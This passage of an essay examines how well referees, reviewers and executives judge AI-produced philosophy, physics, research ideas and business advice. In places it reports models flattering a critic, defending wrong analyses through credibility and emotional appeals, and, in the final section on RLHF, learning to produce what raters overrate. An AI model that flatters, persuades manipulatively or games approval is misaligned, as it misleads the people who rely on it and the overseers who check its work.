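These reports are encouraging, but they cover only the papers that an editor or referee suspected. A good AI paper, or an empty one with better style, might have passed as human. Some AI text certainly gets through. The philosopher Max Noichl estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and the threshold for flagging a paper. That assistance could be anything from polished grammar to a generated argument, so the estimate does not show that referees are accepting bad philosophy.

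Referees who rely on their sense of style can easily wrongly accuse an author of using AI. Braham shared a quiz on telling human hotel reviews from AI ones, on which colleagues scored between 53% and 66%. Sam Duncan scored 75% and objected, reasonably, that short, formulaic reviews are harder to classify than a long paper. But suppose a referee recognises 75% of AI papers, wrongly suspects 25% of human ones, and reads submissions of which 12% are AI-written. Out of 100 papers, the referee will suspect 9 written by AI and 22 written by humans, so about seven in ten suspicions will be false.

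Even a referee who is confident that a paper is AI-written may not persuade the editor. One associate professor told Daily Nous they were completely convinced, after about 20 minutes, that a submission was mostly or entirely AI-written. The editor was less sure, so the professor had to write comments for an author who might not have written the paper. The social scientist Kevin Munger had similar trouble outside philosophy. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), he describes receiving three largely or substantially AI-generated papers to review within two months. None had an accurate disclosure of AI use. The editors said they would not act on this, though Munger could mention the concern in a critical review.

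Judging work on its content avoids these disputes, and Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, recommends that editors leave the question of authorship alone. Schuklenk has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years and blames AI drafting for an exponential rise in submissions across academic journals. The drawback of this policy is that a referee may need hours to establish that a polished paper has no argument, while its author can replace it in minutes. One commenter proposed rejecting such papers without comments, so that their authors could not feed the comments to a model and submit a better disguised version.

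### When the referee uses AI too

Overworked referees can also hand their reviewing to a model. In Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, a PhD student describes two referee reports on a rejected paper. One recommended rejection, and the other was positive and suggested substantial revisions. The student later concluded from the positive report's style and from detection software that an AI had written it.

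Another commenter tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, on a rough draft of about 5,000 words that ignored a major body of relevant literature. Claude missed the omission and a doubtful inference, raised two trivial worries, and called the draft publishable after minor revisions. This case and the student's suggest that AI referees are lenient, but two anecdotes cannot establish it. A defender of AI refereeing replied that models do better on narrow tasks, such as extracting the premises of one section and checking whether the conclusion follows. Answers to these tasks are also the easiest for a human to check.

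Publishers mostly forbid using AI to review papers. Elsevier bars reviewers from using it to assess a paper, and BJPS tells referees never to use it to formulate a report. Much of the concern is about confidentiality, but the philosopher Brian Weatherson also raised a concern about quality. A careful referee who used AI as a double check might write a better report, he argued, but if journals allowed this, enough other referees might let the model do everything that reports would get worse on average.

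Another problem is that the referee's check may not be independent of the author's. An author can revise a paper until Claude finds nothing wrong with it. If the referee then asks Claude for a verdict, Claude will probably approve the paper whether or not it is sound, and in Goldman's terms its agreement adds almost no evidence. A human referee who overlooks different things still provides evidence, even if they are no more accurate than Claude.

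### A competition for AI essays

The philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley have organised an AI philosophy competition, funded by the research organisation Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three original essays by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, and entrants had to explain how in a separate report. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, as well as Easwaran and Greco. They will announce the results at the end of January 2027. The prizes are $3,000 for the best essay and up to $5,000 for creative methods.

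The competition will give strong judges AI philosophy from people who are trying to make it good, which editors don't get in their inboxes. A win will still be hard to interpret. If an entrant generated 200 essays and submitted the best, the entrant supplied much of the judgement, so the reports on method will matter as much as the prizes. The judges also know that every essay is mostly AI-generated, and they have no human essays for comparison. Publishing each judge's scores would at least show whether the judges agree about which essays are good.

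Judges of another new prize will not know how much AI contributed. The Marc Sanders Foundation, which awards prizes in philosophy, will run a one-time competition in 2027 for essays in the philosophy of mind. Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, reports that authors may use AI but must remove anything that would reveal whether they did. If the foundation asked authors afterwards whether they had used AI, it could compare the judges' scores for essays written with and without it. But weaker writers might be keener to use AI, so a fair comparison would have to assign AI help at random.

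## What happened when an AI's idea in theoretical physics passed peer review?

Theoretical physicists share far more settled technique than philosophers do, so a specialist can sometimes show by argument alone that a paper is mistaken. In late 2025 *Physics Letters B* published a peer-reviewed paper by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. The paper's main idea came from OpenAI's model GPT-5. Hsu believes it was the first such paper in theoretical physics, and OpenAI executives publicised it. Within days of his announcement, another physicist objected that GPT-5's idea answered a different question from the one in the paper.

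### Is quantum mechanics exactly linear?

In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a system's state changes over time. Normally the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state it acts on. This makes the theory linear, meaning that any weighted sum of two possible histories is also a possible history. In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg explored theories in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state, for instance through a small extra term proportional to the average value of some measurable quantity.

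Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether such a nonlinear theory can be compatible with special relativity. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so each divides spacetime into a different series of "nows". A relativistic theory must make the same predictions whichever series a physicist uses, a requirement called foliation independence.

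Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed a version of quantum theory in which a physicist can push the present moment forward a little at one place at a time. Take two places, *x* and *y*, too far apart for light to pass between them in the time available. Pushing forward at *x* and then at *y* must produce the same state as doing it in the opposite order. GPT-5 worked out what this requires of a nonlinear theory. If *H* is the ordinary Hamiltonian at a place and *N* is the extra, state-dependent term, the condition is:

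[*H*(x) + *N*(x), *H*(y) + *N*(y)] + iħ(δ_y *N*(x) − δ_x *N*(y)) = 0

The square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the reverse order, and ħ is a constant of nature. The part in round brackets arises only in nonlinear theories. Pushing forward at *y* alters the state, which may alter the extra term at *x*. The size of that change is δ_y *N*(x).

Hsu applies the condition to three nonlinear theories. In a local version of Weinberg's theory, the extra term at each point depends only on an average at the same point. This version passes as long as operators at *x* and *y* give the same result in either order, a property called microcausality. A theory whose extra term depends on averages at distant points fails. A theory by the physicists Kaplan and Rajendran also fails, although they made its extra term depend only on averages in a point's past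 to rule out influences faster than light. Hsu argues separately that microcausality breaks down in nonlinear theories, which would cast doubt on even the local version of Weinberg's theory.

### Models checking models

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu describes how the idea arose. He was testing how well GPT-5 understood a paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics that he had co-written in 2014. GPT-5 summarised the paper correctly and offered to sketch a Tomonaga–Schwinger version. Hsu accepted, and the reply contained the key equation.

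Hsu developed the idea with a procedure he calls generate and verify. One model produces research, and another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, looks for mistakes in it. In his podcast, he reads out a typical instruction, in which he tells the second model that it is a world-class theoretical physicist and asks it to review each equation and reasoning step. He repeats the cycle to see whether the models come to agree. He treats agreement as a fairly good sign and continued disagreement as a strong warning, but neither as proof.

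The procedure did help Hsu with at least one bad idea. A model suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which is outside his area. The checking models never agreed about the suggestion, and after studying the subject Hsu concluded that a nonlinear theory would probably violate the theorems' assumptions. When a referee asked him to test Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, GPT-5 produced an answer that Gemini and Qwen-Max at first got wrong but accepted after several cycles. Hsu also checked it himself.

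GPT-5's condition passed all these checks. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu also used DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 in the final rounds. At the end he consulted Google's research system Co-Scientist, and its output also agreed with the results.

### The right answer to another question

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London who works on combining quantum matter with classical gravity, replied on 9 December in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025). He wrote down a linear counterpart of each of the three nonlinear theories, then compared how GPT-5's condition classified the linear and nonlinear versions.

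| What the Hamiltonian combines | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities at a single point | Passes | Passes, if microcausality holds |
| Quantities at distant points | Fails | Fails |
| Quantities at a point and in its past | Fails | Fails |

The two columns match, so the result does not depend on whether a theory is nonlinear. It depends on whether the Hamiltonian is *local*, meaning built from quantities at single points. The theories that failed in Hsu's paper were nonlinear, but they failed because they were also nonlocal.

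Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had found the real conflict between nonlinearity and relativity about 35 years earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled particles whose spins always turn out to be opposite. Bob's Hamiltonian contains a Weinberg-type term proportional to the average value of his particle's spin. Up and down are equally likely at first, so the average and the term are both zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds spin up, Bob's particle is immediately in the spin-down state, however far away he is. The average is then −1, and the term is no longer zero. Gisin showed that effects of this kind would allow faster-than-light messages. GPT-5's condition cannot detect this problem because it compares two small steps forward in time and involves neither a measurement nor an entangled pair.

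Someone who reworked the algebra in Hsu's paper could find it all correct and still miss that the condition doesn't detect nonlinearity. The examples are also misleading, because two of the three nonlinear theories fail the condition, as they would if it did detect nonlinearity. To discover the problem, a reader has to try a case that is not in the paper, such as a linear theory that is nonlocal, which acts like a control group in an experiment. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit reports on his blog, Not Even Wrong, that Lean code now exists for an OpenAI proof in quantum field theory. Checking Hsu's paper in Lean could confirm only that the condition follows from its assumptions, and would not supply this control.

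Oppenheim himself did not see the problem at first. When he published *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025) on his blog, he thought the paper had merely rediscovered something known and wrote that he had no reason to believe it was wrong. In an update on 7 December, he wrote that closer inspection had revealed "a more significant problem".

### Does microcausality break down?

Hsu acknowledges in the paper that the local theory passes if microcausality holds, so the paper's broader conclusion depends on the argument that microcausality fails. In ordinary quantum mechanics, one fixed transformation evolves every state in time and preserves the relations between operators. In a nonlinear theory, the transformation depends on the state, so Hsu infers that nothing guarantees those relations will be preserved.

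Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, points out in *AI's First Physics Paper* that this reasoning shows only that microcausality *need not* hold. Kajuri suspects that it does hold when the nonlinear term is local. Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center for Physics in Budapest went further in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), arguing that once the starting state is given, the transformation is an ordinary one after all and preserves the relations between operators. Diósi later worked this out for any Hamiltonian that depends on the state through averages, with solved examples, in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026).

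Hsu had also relied on his 2014 result that nonlinear evolution instantly entangles distant objects. Diósi replied that the nonlinear term in that work was nonlocal, and that a local term does not create entanglement. Oppenheim had found the same confusion between nonlinear and nonlocal in the use of GPT-5's condition, but here it came from Hsu's reading of his own earlier research.

Oppenheim says that the local nonlinear theory violates relativity because Alice's measurement affects Bob instantly, but Diósi says that the theory still satisfies foliation independence, even though it allows signals faster than light. Diósi considers GPT-5's condition a proper test of foliation independence and says the paper was wrong to argue that local theories fail it. On both accounts, the local theory passes the condition and the signalling problem has a different source, so the paper does not establish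 its general conclusion.

### Hsu's defence

In a comment on Oppenheim's blog, Hsu replied that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the new condition, even though they believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument. He suggested that the condition might therefore be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. In the podcast (dated 18 December in Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, 2025), he called the condition necessary but not sufficient and rejected the charge of publishing AI "slop".

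This defence of the equation is reasonable, because a test can miss some bad theories and still be right about the ones it rejects. Kajuri considers the result on Kaplan and Rajendran's theory potentially the most important in the paper, and would have been impressed if a graduate student had proposed the central idea. But the defence does not cover the claim about nonlinear theories in general, and Oppenheim thinks the paper never seriously addresses the loophole that Kaplan and Rajendran claim.

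Kajuri also raised a problem that could undermine the equation. In the 1990s Torre and Varadarajan showed that, in more than two dimensions, the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach breaks down even for the simplest kind of field, because evolution between arbitrary slices is generally not a legitimate quantum transformation. GPT-5 had not connected their work with the problem. Hsu answered that their result concerns the accumulated change between distant slices, whereas his condition concerns tiny steps. Kajuri had already allowed that some version of the condition might survive, and the question remains open.

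Physicists still propose nonlinear theories. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, develop one that they say avoids faster-than-light signals, because a measurement changes the state only where light from the measurement could have arrived. Gisin and Polchinski's argument assumes instead that a measurement changes distant states at once, so physicists can still debate whether some nonlinear theory is viable.

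Hsu continues to present the paper as a success. In his *Spectator* article *How useful is AI for research?* (2026), he warns that a model's most dangerous mistake is a persuasively written conceptual error, but does not mention that critics had found one in his paper. As of September 2026, Diósi was still citing the comment as a preprint, so a reader who finds the paper in the journal may not learn of the dispute.

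### Who missed the problem

Hsu has published physics for more than 35 years and had worked on this very topic. The referee asked him to test a rival theory, which suggests a closer reading than the Bogdanov twins got from referees who mostly corrected their spelling. The checking models' agreement was weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of models. They came from several companies but had learned from much of the same literature, and Hsu asked them to examine the steps of the argument, not whether it addressed the right question.

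Newer models did little better. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none identified the error until he pointed them towards it, though GPT-5.1 did notice that the paper contributed nothing new. GPT-5.1 then told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one", but its agreement is worth little unless it would also have rejected a false objection. Oppenheim could have tested this by giving it one. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of how the best current ones would do.

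In his paper's acknowledgements, Hsu says that he used AI mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. Only the companion article says that GPT-5 supplied the central idea. A referee who saw just the paper would have had no reason to ask whether Hsu had chosen the test on good grounds or had accepted a model's suggestion.

### How common are such papers?

An error rate cannot be estimated from one paper, and this one was not chosen at random. Oppenheim examined it because of the publicity, and an ordinary paper with the same flaw might never get that attention. The flaw is not unique to AI. In a comment on the Not Even Wrong post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that hundreds if not thousands of peer-reviewed papers confuse terms such as nonlocality and nonlinearity. Oppenheim gives a human example, a *Nature* paper by Aziz and Howl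 on gravity and entanglement that he says contains at least two significant mistakes. Woit replied to another commenter that the Bogdanovs' papers were immediately recognisable as nonsense, but that an expert needs some effort to find the flaw in Hsu's.

New papers are easier to count than wrong ones, but the counts can mislead. Woit, in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Not Even Wrong, 2026), searched the preprint server arXiv for papers in high-energy theory and found 1,192 for December 2025, up from 780 a year earlier, and 1,137 for January, up from 659. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, confirmed the numbers but noticed that the search used the date of each paper's latest version. A revised paper therefore drops out of its original month, which makes recent months look busier by comparison. Woit did not count how many of the papers used AI, and nobody knows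 how many contain errors like the one in Hsu's.

The server's rules target cruder failures. Since July 2026, authors who submit unchecked AI output have risked a year's suspension, but CERN Courier (2026) reports that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a model's leftover instructions. Hsu's paper would pass, since its references are real and he checked the equations. A moderator told Data & Society that polished, well-referenced but meaningless papers are often impossible to spot without more careful reading.

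Amateurs now use chatbots to produce theories. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons received some from readers after describing serious AI-assisted research, and replied in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* that physicists are specialists, so a person who sends a theory to the wrong one probably doesn't know the field. This is a sensible way to decide what to read, but it is evidence about the sender and doesn't refute the theory. Some amateurs do get published. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026) reports criticism of one author's lack of credentials, and an academic replied in the comments that the paper had passed peer review. Neither the missing credentials nor the peer review shows whether the physics is right.

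Hsu himself expects non-experts, including PhD students, to produce large volumes of "subtly incorrect output" if they use AI in frontier research. Experts who have used it successfully report checking its work extensively. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude through more than 110 drafts of a paper in two weeks, instead of the usual year. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) calls the paper rigorous but says that expertise in the field was essential for judging Claude's accuracy. In another project, an internal OpenAI model took 12 hours to prove a result that GPT-5.2 Pro had proposed. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that four physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. Latent Space reports that the results for a follow-up paper on gravity took less than three days to generate and three weeks to verify. An amateur can now generate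 results about as quickly but usually cannot verify them.

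## Do plans and research ideas that look good hold up when tried?

When no experiment is feasible, a physicist who doubts a result can only examine the argument for it. Business plans and many research ideas are easier to test because someone can carry them out. The outcome then shows how accurately judges rated the plan or idea beforehand, provided that the outcome depends mainly on quality rather than luck.

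### Why one outcome proves little

Suppose a good business plan succeeds 70% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, because demand, competitors and the wider economy also matter. One success multiplies the odds that the plan was good by 70/50, or 1.4, so someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that it was good should now think there is a 58% chance. After a failure, they should think there is a 38% chance. Delay makes results even harder to interpret, because managers will usually have revised a ten-year plan several times before the results arrive, and it is unclear which version the results test.

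The company also never sees what would have happened otherwise. In 2023 Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed 640 small Kenyan businesses, half of which had access to an AI adviser. Average monthly profits rose by 28% in the half without it. An owner who took the adviser's advice and saw profits rise by a quarter over the same months might well have credited the adviser, even though that rise was smaller than the average without it.

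Profits also varied widely between businesses. Before the trial, the average profit was 19,550 shillings a month and the standard deviation was 23,420, so an owner whose profits rose by 15% because of good advice would earn more than a randomly chosen owner without the advice only about 54% of the time. Some of the variation is due to business size rather than luck, but an outsider cannot easily separate the two from one firm's accounts.

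Research ideas in computing are much easier to test. A researcher can try one in weeks and compare it directly with existing methods, and investigators can have researchers try dozens at once.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

The best evidence comes from two studies at Stanford University. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models, for instance to make them less biased or better at mathematics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote proposals on the same topics.

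A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell which of the rewritten proposals came from AI and which from humans were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Finally, 79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was statistically significant. Si picked the most promising AI ideas by hand for a third group, which scored 5.34 overall.

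The study compared the system's ideas with experts' ordinary ideas, not their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

The reviewers' scores were also unreliable. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at the NeurIPS 2021 conference agreed 66% of the time. A proposal's overall score correlated strongly with how exciting the reviewers found it (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

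Reviewers also could not see how repetitive the system was, because they read only a few proposals each. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic, all but about 200 were near-duplicates of earlier ones.

### After a hundred hours of work

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. They assigned 19 human ideas and 24 from the AI system at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

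| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work began, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly further on every measure, which is strong evidence that their early lead was not real. The evidence that the human ideas were better is weaker. If every review counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. When the reviews of each project are averaged into one score, none of the final differences is significant.

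The average project in either group would have been rejected by a major AI conference, since an overall score of 4 on the reviewers' scale means rejection and 3 means clear rejection.

The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that their success was hard to predict. The second reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had rarely raised. One AI proposal called for a dataset that turned out not to exist.

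The quality of the ideas may not explain the whole fall. The researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the average AI idea than on the average human one, though reviewers rated the code equally good and the papers equally faithful to the original proposals. Six AI proposals had promised evaluations by human experts, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic ones, but leaving those six out did not change the result. Chance probably contributed a little. The AI ideas in the second study had scored 5.65 for excitement, compared with 5.18 and 5.45 for the two groups of AI ideas in the first. Lucky scores tend to fall when someone rates the same thing again, but that could account for at most about half a point of the 1.76-point fall in excitement.

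The results suggest that the reviewers' early scores were nearly useless for predicting which individual ideas would succeed. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. But there were too few projects to establish that the early scores were so uninformative. For the AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Noise in the reviews would also make any real correlation look weaker.

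Si and colleagues warn that the results may not extend beyond prompting methods to research that needs large-scale training or data collection. Models have also become much more capable since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. They are better evidence about the reviewers, who were experienced researchers and overrated the AI ideas by more than a point on every measure. Nobody can run the second study in philosophy, so reviewers there could make the same mistake and never find out.

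*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that models produce with the range in published papers, which can reveal repetition that someone reading a single proposal would miss. Trying ideas out is also getting easier, because coding agents have improved greatly since 2025, when Si and colleagues considered them too unreliable to do the work of their 43 researchers. Agents help most when a program can carry out the whole idea, and much less with a plan to enter a new market.

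### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

Otis and colleagues could measure the effect of business advice because they had a control group. They randomly chose which owners could send questions over WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and gave the others a business training guide. All the owners reported revenue and profits in three surveys before the adviser became available and up to four afterwards.

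On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But when the researchers split the businesses by their earlier performance, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, and the stronger half did about 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between the two halves was significant.

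*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker and stronger business owners received much the same advice, a mix of generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas specific to their business. Weaker owners tended to act on the generic suggestions, which raised their costs or reduced their profit margins. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

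The researchers conclude that the owners' judgement explains the difference. This is plausible, but the trial does not prove it, because the researchers randomised access to the adviser, not which suggestions owners followed. A struggling owner might choose suggestions as wisely as a successful one but have less money to carry them out. Surveys about management, innovation and access to information did not settle the question, since none of the seven measures showed a reliable effect after the researchers corrected for testing several measures.

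Whatever the explanation, a judge who read only the adviser's messages could not have predicted the result. "Lower your prices" is good advice for some shops but would ruin others. The judge has to know the shop's margins, its customers and what its owner is likely to do to assess that advice.

### Consultants who challenged the model

BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Generative AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4. About 90% of them did better with its help on a creative task, and they did best when they left its output unedited. But even though they assess business advice for a living, they trusted GPT-4 too much on a business problem that was beyond its abilities.

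Business students with work experience graded the creative work on criteria that included writing quality and persuasiveness. The improvement therefore shows that GPT-4 helped consultants produce proposals that readers liked. It does not show whether the proposals would have made money, just as judging the research ideas before anyone carried them out did not show whether they would work.

Steven Randazzo and colleagues later examined what happened when 244 BCG consultants questioned a model's analysis. According to Stackpole (2026), the replies defended the analysis more forcefully, even when it was wrong, by stressing the model's credibility, adding further reasoning and appealing to the consultants' emotions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the consultants received large amounts of data and analysis they had not asked for.

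A consultant can learn as little from this persistence as the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim could from GPT-5.1's agreement with him. A model's defence of its answer is evidence that the answer is right only if the model defends right answers more readily than wrong ones.

Hila Lifshitz, one of Randazzo's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", referring to the common safeguard of having a person approve a model's work. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because a person can check the work without arguing with the model. Stackpole reports that the researchers themselves recommend checking outside the conversation. For example, a consultant can recalculate a profit margin from the original accounts, and the model's arguments won't affect the result.

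### The same strategy for every company

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), an early test of models as strategists, used data from a start-up accelerator and a competition. It reported that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This result is encouraging only to the extent that entrepreneurs and investors can recognise a good strategy before it is tried.

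A newer study, which tested models on many cases, found that they tended to give the same strategic advice whatever company they were advising. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, presented ChatGPT, Claude and other models with seven common strategic choices, such as whether to make a product distinctive or compete as a supplier of a standard good. The models mostly preferred making products distinctive, using AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and thinking long-term rather than short-term. The researchers call this "trendslop" because the favoured options are also the fashionable ones. According to University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, giving the models more detail about the company reduced the bias only modestly.

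The study reveals a fault in the models' advice without needing any company's results. The advice stayed the same when the facts of the case changed, though it often should have changed too. Philosophers showed the opposite fault in the experiments on moral puzzles, where their verdicts changed with the order of the questions. If some companies ought to compete on price, a model that recommends distinctive products to nearly all of them must be giving some of them bad advice. The study cannot show which ones, and the fashionable option may be correct for a particular company.

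This helps reconcile the study with the earlier, more favourable one. An executive who asks for one strategy sees a well-argued case for a distinctive product and has no reason to suspect that a competitor received the same case. The reviewers who read a few of the 4,000 research ideas were in a similar position. An executive can partly test whether the advice is generic by changing important facts, such as describing customers who care only about price, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

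Levina compares the models to a recent MBA graduate or junior consultant who repeats what is popular. Giving junior consultants the same cases would show whether they do this too.

### Who is impressed by corporate jargon?

Fashionable advice works partly because some readers like its language. Littrell (2026) measured this appeal in *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* by adapting the method that psychologists had used to study pseudo-profound statements. In four studies, 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada rated how much "business savvy" statements showed. Some statements were real quotations from business leaders, and a computer had assembled the others from corporate buzzwords.

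Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*, reports that people who were more impressed by corporate jargon did worse on tests of reasoning and when asked how they would handle various situations at work. Their taste for jargon predicted these workplace decisions better than any other measure in the study. The Washington Times (2026) adds that the link remained after Littrell accounted for job satisfaction and trust in supervisors, and that the new scale predicted decisions better than an existing scale of general bullshit receptivity.

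Education did not seem to protect people. Littrell told Fortune (2026) that the results were similar whether or not most participants in a study had a university degree. Susceptibility also depends on the subject, so a manager who dismisses talk of "vibrational energies" may still admire a "customer differentiated value proposition".

This is some evidence that people who enjoy empty business language are worse judges of business questions, but the participants responded to imaginary situations, and nobody observed what happened to a company as a result. Littrell next wants to compare the scores with sales figures and performance ratings, and warns employers not to use the scale in hiring. People who liked the jargon were also more likely to find mission statements inspiring and to see their supervisors as charismatic, so some of them may rate everything highly, which is hard to distinguish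 from poor judgement.

Littrell advises readers to restate an impressive message as a plain claim and ask what evidence would support it. This works well against buzzwords, but it would have worked less well on the proposals in the Stanford study, which described their methods clearly and were still overrated.

### Which parts of a strategy can be checked?

A plan contains many smaller claims, and some of them can be tested long before the plan succeeds or fails. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay introducing a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, divides strategic questions into four levels:

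| Question | How to check an answer |
|---|---|
| What will happen if present trends continue? | Record forecasts and score them later |
| What will happen if we take a familiar action? | Try it on a random selection of customers or branches |
| What would happen if we did something new to us? | Run a pilot, and forecast its results first |
| What new kind of business would solve this problem? | Mostly by judgement |

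The questions come from the essay, and the suggested checks are only a rough guide. At the first level, planners can give their forecasts dates and probabilities, such as an 80% chance of 500 customers by June. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments worked much the same way.

Many small forecasts are better evidence of a planner's skill than one large outcome. Suppose a good planner gets 70% of yes-or-no forecasts right and a poor one gets 50%, the same gap as between the good and poor plans above. One correct forecast multiplies the odds that the planner is good by 1.4. Getting 14 out of 20 right multiplies them by about 5, and getting 28 out of 40 right multiplies them by about 27. These figures assume that the forecasts are independent. If all 40 depend on whether there is a recession, they provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

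A planner who chooses the questions can choose easy ones, so it is safer for someone else to set them and to ask whoever proposed the rival plan the same questions. This works equally well for human and AI planners, and it doesn't require judging how persuasive either plan is.

At the second level, experiments can provide the comparison that a single company's history lacks. In the essay's example, the delivery company DoorDash notices that customers with discount coupons buy more. Many of them would have bought anyway, but DoorDash could measure how many extra sales the coupons cause by running a trial that sends them to randomly chosen customers.

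Plans at higher levels are harder to test. The essay describes how Apple succeeded in designing its own smartphone chips and then decided to do the same for laptops. A company in that position can forecast a prototype's speed and cost and then measure them, but it cannot measure how it would have fared ten years later if it had kept buying chips from others. Forecasts also cannot show whether the company is pursuing the right goal.

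The essay predicts that managers will first use AI for the strategy tasks where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than those that require the deepest reasoning. That would be a sensible way to delegate, as long as they don't treat a good record on sales forecasts as proof that a model can also choose which business a company should be in.

Publicly registering a prediction in advance also limits what researchers can claim afterwards. Before their second study, Si and colleagues registered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently once researchers had carried them out. The human ideas scored higher on average on every measure, but the team reported that it had too few projects to confirm the hypothesis.

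## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The reviewers in the Stanford study overrated AI research ideas, but no model learned from their scores. When developers train a model on ratings, as they do in RLHF, the model learns to produce more of whatever the raters overrate.

### Picking the best-looking answer

The simplest way to use ratings is to have a model write, say, 100 answers to a question and keep the one a judge scores highest. Suppose judged quality and true quality both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the correlation between them is ρ. The winner's judged quality is about 2.5 on average, but its expected true quality is 2.5ρ, which is 2.0 if ρ is 0.8 and 0.5 if ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.2, the winner is worse than the model's average answer about 30% of the time.

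The winning answer scores about 2.5 either way, so the judge can't tell from the score how good it is. Choosing from more answers widens the gap between score and true quality. With ρ at 0.2, the top-scoring answer out of 10,000 scores about 3.9, but its expected true quality is below 0.8.

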